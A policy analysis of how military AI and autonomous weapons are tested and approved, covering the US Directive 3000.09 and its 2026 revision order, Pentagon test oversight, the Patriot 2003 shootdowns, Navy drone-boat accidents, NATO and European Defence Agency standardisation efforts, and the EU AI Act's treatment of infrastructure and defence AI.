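An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs approval twice. Before formal development, three officials review the design: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that it allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and has adequate test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three examine the test evidence, operator training, controls, monitoring and final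 legal review. A substantially modified weapon must go through both stages again. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

Outsiders know little about how the directive works in practice. Lawfare, citing a congressional report, writes that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019.

### How this differs from a fixed standard

The designer of an autonomous weapon knows what the three officials will examine but not how good the results have to be, whereas a developer working to DO-178C can read the list of objectives before writing any code. Tests must give "sufficient confidence", and designers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive gives no figure for either. It lists minimum thresholds for risk and reliability among the research priorities that the under secretary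 for research oversees. The same official must ensure that all the non-AI parts of a weapon have "concrete, testable requirements". For the AI, the matching task is the much harder one of turning the department's ethical principles into testable requirements.

Suppose a drone attacks 200 vehicles in trials, two of them civilian. It would fail a standard that allowed one wrongful attack in a thousand. The officials could approve it for a tank battle in an empty desert but refuse it for a city, then approve it for the city too if the war went badly.

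There is a good case for some of this flexibility, because the harm a weapon does depends heavily on where a commander sends it, and laboratory tests cannot establish whether a future attack would be lawful. But officials can lower their expectations after seeing the results, and nobody outside would notice. The review is more independent than a programme manager's approval, since the under secretary for policy does not buy weapons, but it lacks a regulator's independence because all the reviewers answer to a defence secretary who wants weapons fielded quickly.

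### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required yearly reviews after that. No update appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption. That is right about the emphasis, but the memorandum also includes measures a safety engineer would ask for. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security. These methods could be the start of a fixed standard, although they would still need a pass mark. The memorandum also requires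 contracts or other measures to prevent companies from making material changes, without the government's knowledge and approval, to AI systems that the forces depend on. Without such a rule, a supplier could update a model on its own servers and the government would not know to retest it.

Analysts disagree about what the new directive should change. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, although the software that directs many drones may soon select the targets. They want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software agent that can select and engage targets once activated. The Maven Smart System, which American forces use for intelligence and targeting, became a formal Pentagon programme in March 2026. Such software would count as semi-autonomous at most, and need no senior review,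 as long as people choose each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes a smaller change, which is to tighten the existing terms because people routinely confuse them.

For testing purposes, Bondar and Mande have the stronger argument. A fault in the directing software would affect every drone it commands, and separate tests of each drone would not find it. But their proposal to also include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill is too broad, because read literally, it would cover software that schedules fuel deliveries.

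### Who does the testing

The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps run most of the trials. Each has an operational test organisation separate from the offices that buy weapons, and can hire outside help, as the Army has done with Parsons. The under secretary for research oversees the earlier development tests.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation provides a check on the services. Congress created the office in 1983, after complaints that the services were too easy on their own weapons. For major programmes and others on its oversight list, the office approves the plans for operational trials and reports its assessment to the defence secretary and Congress. By law, a major programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until the office has reported. The office is the closest thing the Pentagon has to an independent assessor, but it does not certify anything, and the department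 may buy a weapon that did badly in its trials.

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and cut its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the department expected to save about $300 million a year. Some duplication is plausible, since the services run the trials themselves. But Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small office might be unable to oversee critical programmes. The remaining staff have to cover ships, aircraft and missiles as well as AI systems, which need frequent retesting.

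The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issues guidance on testing AI in weapons and helps develop common test tools. It is also responsible for speeding up the adoption of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. That responsibility can easily conflict with its work on testing.

Of the two, oversight seems to have had less attention. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a 14 October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The AI office's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. The working council for responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials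 told the GAO that other work, such as guidance on generative AI, took priority.

These gaps affect weapons directly, since Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan. Reviewers cannot easily hold a weapon to a plan that is nearly half unfinished. Officials acknowledged that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects the GAO surveyed included work on recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

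### Faster adoption and new duties from Congress

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the AI office to get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release. He also set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, although it has its own waiver procedure.

Congress has been putting some of the oversight into law through the annual defence authorisation acts.

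| Act and section | Signed | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024, section 251 | December 2023 | Tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and explain it |
| Fiscal year 2025, section 1066 | December 2024 | Report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons |
| Fiscal year 2026, section 1061 | December 2025 | Tell Congress about any waiver issued under the directive |
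| Fiscal year 2026, section 1533 | December 2025 | Set up a team to assess AI models by June 2026, complete an assessment framework by June 2027, and assess major systems by January 2028 |

The first three duties concern disclosure. They let Congress object, but they set no technical requirements, and the committees need not share what they learn with the public.

Section 1533 goes further because it requires a common framework for assessing models, including their performance and security. But if the AI office meets the January strategy's 30-day target, many generations of models will reach the forces before the framework is due.

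More legislation may follow. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress in July, but the panel's approval does not make the rules binding.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system contained no machine learning when it killed three allied airmen in Iraq, but the circumstances are very relevant to machine learning. One Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radar missile and killed its two crew. Another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

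The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its findings in January 2005. Patriot had done well at its main job. It engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. The board did not have enough data to establish the exact cause of either shootdown, but it identified three weaknesses:

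- The identification transponders performed very poorly. Training exercises had already exposed this problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- The batteries had too little information about what else was in the air, because the wider air-defence network did not share it well.
- Patriot's operating method was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

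Patriot's automatic method suited the war its designers had prepared for, with heavy missile attacks and little time to think. In Iraq, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot faced nine missiles. Two of its eleven engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles over the same number of sorties, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. Software with the same fault could therefore have looked excellent in a war with more enemy missiles.

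The British inquiry into the Tornado similarly found that the classification rules were far too broad for the threat from Iraq, because they described anti-radar missiles from around the world. A neural network trained on a worldwide collection of missiles could have the same problem, and its developers would have no written rule to tighten.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. All of these are necessary, because an operator who can stop a launch will rarely do so if the screen shows a missile and every exercise has taught the crew to trust the screen. Testers should therefore use real crews and scenarios in which most of the aircraft are friendly. Under Directive 3000.09, a battery like this would still need realistic tests, but it would probably qualify for the defensive exemption from senior review.

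### The Navy's drone boats in 2025

The details of the Navy's recent drone boat accidents are less certain. In August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents during tests off California, relying on a video and on people familiar with the programme. In July, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies made the two boats. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Rescuers recovered the captain.

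The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that in another test that May, more than a dozen boats running Anduril software had rejected commands and sat idle.

The video leaves little doubt about the collision, but the causes are less clear. Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. The Navy does not appear to have published an investigation that would confirm this.

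The clearest change reported afterwards was that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from private firms for the Pentagon, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of autonomy software. The pause does not show what engineers repaired or what tests the repaired software had to pass.

Trials are partly meant to find faults, and a collision off California is much better than one in a convoy under attack. Still, the accidents suggest two tests. The first is to check with several boats at once what happens when one stops, because stopping is a sensible fallback for a boat in trouble but puts an obstacle in the way of the others. The second is to test the connection between one company's software and another company's boat, since each firm can test its own part thoroughly and still miss a fault there. The boats were probably unarmed, in which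 case Directive 3000.09 would not have required either test.

### Language models and the missing operational design domain

A general-purpose language model, unlike a drone boat, usually has no definite job or place of use. In July 2025 the AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Staff can ask a single such model to draft a letter, summarise intelligence and compare plans of attack.

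Engineers could write down the helicopter weight estimator's operational design domain as a short list of ranges, but requests to a language model have no comparable limits. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible requests of 100 fragments. There are also too many possible camera images to test them all, but a tester can at least describe the weather, distance and lighting they should cover. There is no agreed measure of whether a new request resembles the ones already tested, and a small change of wording can change the answer.

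Testers often cannot simply count the model's errors, because there is no agreed right answer. Two competent officers may rank three plans differently, for example. The user can also change the task halfway through a conversation, which takes the model outside the domain the testers had in mind.

A narrower use is easier to test. If a model only copies map coordinates from reports in a standard format, and ordinary code checks that those coordinates appear in the original, then the use has a defined type of input, a correct answer and a simple monitor. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 representative reports without an error would show an error rate below one in a thousand at 95% confidence. A team could run that test within the Pentagon's 30 days, but it could not do the same for every use that staff might think of.

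In early 2026 Anthropic, an AI supplier to the Pentagon, wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

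Whatever the merits of that dispute, a contract negotiation is a poor way to establish what a model can safely do. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to make sure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on, so the government's own testers have to find the limits of safe use.

### Are safety thresholds falling?

Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the limits are already loosening. They start from the risk threshold, the amount of risk a society is willing to accept. Engineers developed these thresholds during the Cold War to judge whether nuclear and other dangerous systems were safe enough, but nobody has agreed on equivalents for AI.

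Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have filled the gap, using the urgency of an arms race and speculative threats to human existence to justify adopting military AI before it meets established requirements. They call part of this process "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of safety engineering's methods and vocabulary with vaguer alternatives. For instance, a developer might describe a model as safe because it refuses to help build a bomb, though this is no evidence that it reads a map correctly. Khlaaf and West want language models in defence to meet the same kind of thresholds as other safety-critical systems, and want the public to have a say in how much harm is acceptable.

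The argument about vocabulary and the warning about speed are both convincing, and Hegseth's 30-day target has since strengthened the warning. The account of the old thresholds is less convincing, at least for defence. The Pentagon's system safety standard has long allowed senior officials to accept a high risk, and Directive 3000.09 never contained a numerical threshold to lower. The capacity to check systems has weakened most clearly, because the test office lost half its staff in the year that the language-model contracts began.

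Supporters of wider use can reply that most language models only advise a person, who then decides, so a mistake need not hurt anyone. They can add that tests designed for flight controls would keep useful tools from staff for years. These arguments are plainly right for a model that drafts a leave policy.

It is less persuasive when the reader cannot check the answer. An officer can compare a translated sentence with the original, but would have to read all 300 pages of a report to discover that a summary left out a hospital. Greater speed can also increase the harm. Suppose a staff checks 20 target files a day and makes a serious mistake in one file out of 500, or one every 25 days. If a model with the same error rate lets them process 1,000 files a day, they will make two serious mistakes a day.

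The word "advisory" is therefore a poor guide to how much testing a use needs. M-25-21, a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, has a better criterion for civilian agencies. It requires precautions, including testing before use, when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A target list that officers nearly always approve would meet this criterion. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, but NSPM-11 calls for rules on those systems that are as consistent with it as appropriate.

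### The White House accord and its auditors

The companies that make the largest models have also agreed to outside checks. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

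The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four of its main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, but that there is no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have settled the standards for the controls.

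An auditor of this kind could check whether a company tests each model before release, who can overrule a bad result, and whether the board hears about it. These checks would help a military customer, particularly if the auditor also confirmed that nobody can alter a model without leaving a record. The audit resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in this respect. The auditors may also examine the models, but they would be hired by the company and examining a general product.

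They would not find out whether a model inside a particular targeting program, using one unit's maps and reports, leaves hospitals off the list when tired officers work through a thousand files. The company may not know about the program if it is secret, and the contractor that built it may not have signed the accord. The Pentagon would have to test the assembled system with its users. Directive 3000.09 requires such tests if the program counts as part of a weapon. If it does not, the assessment framework that Congress wants by June 2027 might require them, depending on how the AI office writes it.

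## NATO and the European Defence Agency: attempts at a shared military standard

British and American rules set out how each country's officials approve their own AI, but both countries expect to fight alongside allies. NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, has long relied on common standards for things like fuel and radio messages, and AI gives member states more reasons to want them.

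Member states' systems have to work together. Suppose a Dutch radar network warns a German air-defence battery that an approaching drone is hostile. If the Dutch software applies that label at 70% confidence and the German crew assumes it means 95%, the message will mislead them even though it arrives in the right format.

The German crew is also relying on AI that another country approved, and it cannot test the Dutch network in the middle of an attack. Unless the two countries share a standard, Germany must either trust the approval without knowing what the Dutch tested, or repeat the tests in advance. If every pair of members negotiated its own agreement to accept each other's approvals, NATO would need 496 agreements.

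### The review board's certification standard

In October 2022 NATO's defence ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each country nominates one expert. NATO asked the board to turn six principles from the alliance's 2021 AI strategy into practical tools without creating unnecessary barriers to adoption. The principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability (including the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves), and bias mitigation.

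The board's main product was to be a certification standard, due by the end of 2023. NATO (2023) announced that work on it had begun on 7 February 2023 and that it would help industries and institutions make sure that new AI and data projects complied with international law and NATO's values.

The board planned a process standard, which would examine how a team runs its project. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it would not measure how often a particular detector misses a drone. Reliability is the easiest of the six principles to test. In its 2021 strategy, NATO required AI to have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and called for testing within those use cases throughout a system's life, including through existing NATO or national certification procedures. National authorities would therefore have continued to do much of the technical checking.

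NATO's own bodies would have to comply with the standard once the board issued it, and their project leaders would periodically assess themselves against the principles. Member countries could choose whether to use the standard. The board's founding document does not mention an outside body that would examine products and issue certificates, so the planned system was much weaker than certification in aviation.

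C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023) reports that David van Weel, a NATO assistant secretary general, still expected the standard by the end of the year when he spoke to journalists on 28 November 2023. No later public statement on its progress and no published text have been found. Nguyen's slides from May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (2024), list the board's tasks as standards, assessments, toolkits and best practices, but do not mention the certification standard. NATO's web page *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, confirms that the board still exists. Its timeline lists the February 2023 meeting but nothing further about the standard.

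NATO may have finished the standard for internal use, merged it into other tools or dropped it. The closest known result is a toolkit. According to Breaking Defense, the head of the Pentagon's responsible-AI team said his office and NATO had jointly adapted the American toolkit to NATO's six principles. A toolkit can help a careful project team, but its use does not prove to an ally that a product works.

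### Shared testing in the 2024 strategy

NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) contrasts the strategy's detailed plans for testing with the brief suggestions in the 2021 version. NATO now wanted to set up the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI, using test centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups. DIANA had expanded its network to 182 test centres in 28 countries that March. The centres should be able to determine whether an AI application is safe to use and follows the six principles.

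The strategy was more modest on certification than the board's original plan. It called for NATO to find out which testers, safety bodies and accreditation services existed, and then develop a "baseline recommendation" of best practices in testing and certification. This order was sensible, since a common certificate means little if the laboratories doing the testing vary in competence. This approach also suggests that NATO did not consider certification settled in mid-2024.

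Since then, NATO has put more emphasis on speed. In June 2025 its leaders agreed a plan to bring new technology into service within 24 months, partly by creating "NATO standards of approval that build trust". A NATO test range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first formal test campaign in March 2026.

UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* describes another project, a quality mark for counter-drone equipment and other defence technology. A trusted party would test a product, and the badge would show buyers how much assurance the tests provided. The article contrasts this with formal certification, which it describes as too slow for the purpose. A badge could save a small country from testing dozens of rival products. For a product with a neural network, however, the badge would have to specify the model version, or a buyer might get a retrained, untested one.

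### The European Defence Agency's white paper

The European Defence Agency helps the defence ministries of EU countries to cooperate. A volunteer working group wrote the agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) to prompt discussion, and it does not bind any government. Ten of its sixteen named authors work for companies, including Airbus, Thales, Indra and the missile maker MBDA. The others come from the agency, the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, and two universities.

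The working group thinks that defence can reuse a good deal of civil work, with additions.

| Civil source | What defence could reuse | What it lacks for defence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, on AI terminology | Names for roles such as developer, operator and auditor | Military terms, including ones for autonomy |
| ISO/IEC 23894 and a framework from the American standards institute NIST | Methods for finding and managing risks | Attention to failed missions as well as safety |
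| ED-324 and EASA's guidance | The W-shaped lifecycle | Reinforcement learning, hybrid AI and very fast updates |
| DO-178C and DO-254 | Development of the software and hardware that run the model | Agreed ways to bound running time on multi-core and graphics processors |

Most existing standards apply to AI in general rather than to a particular sector. The working group also wants methods for "data frugality", meaning training with little data. For example, a country may have only a handful of recordings of an enemy's newest missile. Developers can add synthetic examples, but someone must then show that these resemble the real missile.

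An enemy can deliberately push a military system outside its operational design domain, so the working group expects certification to rely less on development evidence and more on runtime assurance. This is reasonable for keeping a drone from flying into the ground, but much less so for recognising targets, which a simple monitor cannot check.

The group is inconsistent about deception. It warns that an enemy could defeat a detector by hiding missile batteries under vegetation overnight, but elsewhere it calls deceptive tricks such as painting tanks pink a remote concern while AI still struggles to drive across country without GPS. Basic driving deserves attention first, but a certifier of target-recognition software would still have to consider deception.

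The white paper's main recommendation on certification is a framework for "incremental qualification". Engineers would test each updated model in controlled conditions, introduce it gradually into live missions and use the results to improve the next version. Thales later called for faster approval of updates, using almost the same example, but this is not independent support because two Thales employees helped write the white paper.

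The recommended gradual introduction is also poorly suited to the problem it is meant to solve, because there is no time for it if the enemy hides its batteries the night before the aircraft fly. The approving authorities could agree in advance which tests an overnight update must pass and who may accept the remaining risk.

The group also recommends a shared repository of AI risks, a common way to evaluate general-purpose models, and a review of which civil standards suit defence. The agency could draw on its network of more than 300 military test centres. The group wants "product-neutral" evaluations, which do not favour one supplier's technology. It does not propose a European certifier for military AI or ask countries to accept each other's approvals.

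### How a NATO standardisation agreement works

If NATO agreed on a technical standard for AI, it would probably use a standardisation agreement, or STANAG. In a STANAG, member countries agree to apply a standard, in whole or in part, so that their forces can work together. The standard usually appears in a separate allied publication.

1. A NATO committee identifies a need, and a group of national experts drafts the text.
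2. NATO sends the draft to every member government. Each can ratify it, ratify it with reservations about particular parts, or decline.
3. When enough countries have ratified it, the NATO Standardization Office issues it.
4. Each country that ratified it writes the standard into its own regulations and contracts, on its own timetable.

NATO cannot force a country to ratify an agreement, or punish it for being slow, because NATO is an alliance of sovereign governments with no regulator over them. Two countries may also ratify the same agreement with different reservations, so a buyer has to read the reservations as well.

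Countries that share a standard must still agree to accept each other's findings, and allies have made such agreements before. Under STANAG 4107, a country that buys equipment abroad can ask the supplier's government to check the quality of the work on its behalf. STANAG 4671 sets airworthiness requirements for large fixed-wing drones, drawing on civil rules for light aircraft. A drone that one country certifies against STANAG 4671 should get permission to fly more easily in other countries that have ratified the agreement.

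These precedents are encouraging, but a drone detector from Spain may have been trained on data that includes no snow, whereas a wing bends in much the same way over Spain and Norway. The detector's approval would have to be shared together with its operational design domain, and the receiving country would have to compare that domain with its own conditions. The approval would also lapse for the receiving country whenever the original country retrained the model, unless the two had agreed how to handle updates.

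### What allies are reluctant to share

Countries keep much of the evidence about military AI secret. Recordings from a fighter's radar can reveal where the aircraft flew and how well the radar detects small targets. The European Defence Agency's working group notes that armed forces often collect very few samples and do not usually disclose them. A country might therefore tell an ally that its detector passed, but refuse to share the data behind the result.

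The test results can be even more sensitive, because they show which attacks a detector would miss, and they are more likely to leak if many allies receive them. Governments also have a commercial reason to withhold poor results, because they want their own manufacturers to win export orders.

Even older equipment has this problem. According to ISC Defence Intelligence's *Standards & Regulation* (2026), checking whether one country's ammunition works in another's guns depends on governments' willingness to share certification data.

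National rules on weapons differ too. Austria, which belongs to the European Defence Agency but not to NATO, has led calls for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, while the United States has opposed one. Countries also conduct their own legal reviews of new weapons, under different treaty obligations. Two allies could agree on how often a weapon identifies its target correctly and still disagree about whether a commander may let it fire without further approval.

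### Shared tests and national decisions

Allies could avoid some of these disagreements by sharing test methods and letting each country decide how to use the results. NATO's baseline recommendation and the European working group's neutral evaluations are both steps towards this approach, although neither organisation has set out a full scheme.

Suppose six countries agree on a trial of 600 drone approaches, with set distances, heights and weather, and a detector misses 12. The miss rate is 2%, and the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate in those conditions is below about 3.2%. A country that wants the detector to alert its sentries might allow a miss rate of 5% and accept it, while one that wants to replace its sentries might allow only 1% and refuse it. A third that expects to fight in snow, which the trial did not include, could accept the shared results and add its own winter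 trial. If the detector missed none of 60 approaches in that trial, the country could be 95% confident that the true miss rate in those conditions is below 5%.

If each of the six countries had run the whole trial, they would have needed 3,600 approaches. Sharing the trial also has drawbacks, because anything it fails to test leaves the same gap in all six countries' defences, and suppliers will learn to design for that trial. Each country should therefore keep some tests of its own.

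A country with secret recordings could also test an ally's model on them in its own laboratory and report only whether the model met an agreed threshold. The ally would have to trust the laboratory and would still have to hand over a model that may be secret. The laboratory should limit the number of attempts, since a supplier that could submit fifty versions might find one that passes by luck.

### Agreements made in 2026

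The most prominent recent agreement is between Britain and the United States. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced on 22 September that the two countries were starting a partnership on AI and autonomy. The British Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office will work together to deliver "trusted, interoperable capabilities" faster. The British government expects the work to help protect infrastructure, sea lanes and airspace.

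The announcement does not describe shared tests or say that either country will accept the other's approvals. Both partner offices exist largely to get AI into service quickly, which suggests that delivery is the priority. They would still be well placed to try a common test on one modest product, such as software that detects drones near a port.

Recognition of approvals between Britain and the United States would probably be lopsided, because Britain buys so much American technology. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that American defence technology is the most advanced but reduces its users' sovereignty somewhat, and that Britain can develop its own AI without giving up the alliance. Accepting American approvals would make Britain more dependent unless British testers could see the evidence and repeat part of the testing. They would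 have good reason to request this, since the Pentagon's independent test office was ordered in 2025 to cut its staff by about half.

Ukraine has more recent combat experience with drones than any NATO member. On 29 October, NATO (2026) announced a memorandum between DIANA and Ukraine that would allow them to develop and test technologies together. Evidence from the front could expose weaknesses that peacetime tests would miss. But commanders under attack rarely record every drone their detectors miss, so the allies would need to agree on how to collect that evidence before they could compare detectors from different countries.

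## The EU AI Act: infrastructure covered, defence excluded

Unlike NATO standards, which members can decline, EU law binds every company that sells in the EU. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most earlier initiatives on AI were ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers some of the AI used in infrastructure but excludes defence. A contractor that serves both markets may therefore be legally required to give its infrastructure customer evidence, while it owes its defence customer only what their contract requires.

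### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk

The Act's main safety duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. For infrastructure, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains, it covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions. Software that drafts letters for a water company, for example, does not qualify because it is not a safety component.

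Most disputes will be about the term "safety component", which the EU redefined in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that only improves efficiency or convenience qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

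The second half of the definition matters because an older explanatory passage, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. Read alone, the passage would cover an extra alarm on a water main but could miss an AI system that runs the pumps. The new definition should cover both, since a failure of the pump controller could also hurt people.

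The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples based on draft guidelines, which may still change.

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing the signals | No | Traffic control works without it |
| Senses pressure in drinking-water pipes | Yes | Safety component in the water supply |
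| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
| Warns a grid control centre of a coming outage, so that staff can switch loads | No | One precaution among several |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid | No | No direct link to harm |

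The two systems that help grid staff respond to problems are hard to tell apart. The Commission also excludes an imbalance forecasting system, even though it accepts that a bad forecast can affect grid stability, but includes a translation tool that lets drivers talk to their control centre. A supplier whose system is near the boundary could probably find an example to support either classification.

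### One drone detector, three customers

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private companies as well as armies. According to Recital 24, the Act excludes these systems because the EU treaties leave national security to member states and international law already governs defence.

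The exclusion depends on purpose, so the Act can cover one use of a piece of software and exclude another. For example, a company could train one model to recognise drones from radar and camera data, and sell it to an army, an airport and a power station.

The Act excludes the army's use of the model, so only the country's own military rules and the contract apply to that use. But the company also sells the model for civil purposes, so it cannot claim that the whole product is "exclusively" for military use, and it must meet any duties that apply to the civil versions.

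Annex III does not list airports or air traffic, so it does not make an airport's detector high-risk. The Act leaves aviation equipment, including airport security equipment, largely to aviation law. The detector's radar must also meet EU rules for radio equipment, but under the 2026 amendment an outside check that concerns only radio interference does not make a product high-risk. An airport could therefore buy the detector without receiving any of the evidence that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

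The power station would receive it. The Commission's examples of high-risk AI include camera, radar and drone-control systems that directly protect electricity sites. The company must then show that the model suits this use, even though the airport's model has identical weights.

If the army later lends its detector to the police to guard a football tournament, the exclusion no longer covers that use, and whoever uses the detector there must make sure it meets any duties that apply. The boundary is less clear when soldiers guard a port against both smugglers and saboteurs. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, warns that national security and public security are hard to distinguish in practice, and that courts may narrow the exclusion.

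The army could ask for the power station's test results as a condition of purchase. They would be a useful start, but they might mostly cover hobby drones in peacetime. An enemy drone may fly lower, send no radio signal and arrive with fifty others.

### What the Act requires

Articles 9 to 15 contain the technical duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces these articles with the recent changes. The table shows how they apply to the detector at the power station.

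| Duty | What the maker would have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Work out how a missed drone or a false alarm could hurt someone, reduce those risks, and test the result |
| Data quality | Use recordings that represent the drones, birds and weather expected around the site |
| Documentation and instructions | State the detector's range, accuracy and known weaknesses |
| Logging | Make the detector record events automatically, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure |
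| Human oversight | Let guards understand, override and stop the system, and warn them about relying on it too much |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Keep performance consistent, and protect against faults and attacks such as tampering with training data |

The maker also needs a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for developing, testing and changing its products. After the sale it must monitor the detector's performance and report serious incidents. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the maker must report it within two days.

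These duties cover most of the weaknesses that the National Academies committee found in machine learning. However, the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a figure. A detector that misses one drone in 20 and another that misses one in 2,000 could both comply if their makers justified those rates for their intended uses.

### Who checks

Makers of infrastructure AI covered by Annex III assess the conformity of their own products, without certification. The maker confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, checks the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which is the maker's claim that the product meets EU law. According to the European Union's amendment, biometric systems, such as face recognition,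 are currently the only Annex III systems that outside bodies assess.

The maker must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A change to a system that keeps learning in service does not count as substantial if the maker planned and assessed it at the start. This could spare a grid company a full reassessment each time a model adjusts to winter demand, if the maker showed in advance how far the model could shift.

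National authorities can inspect a system once it is on the market, demand its documents and order its withdrawal. They can fine a large company that breaches the high-risk duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

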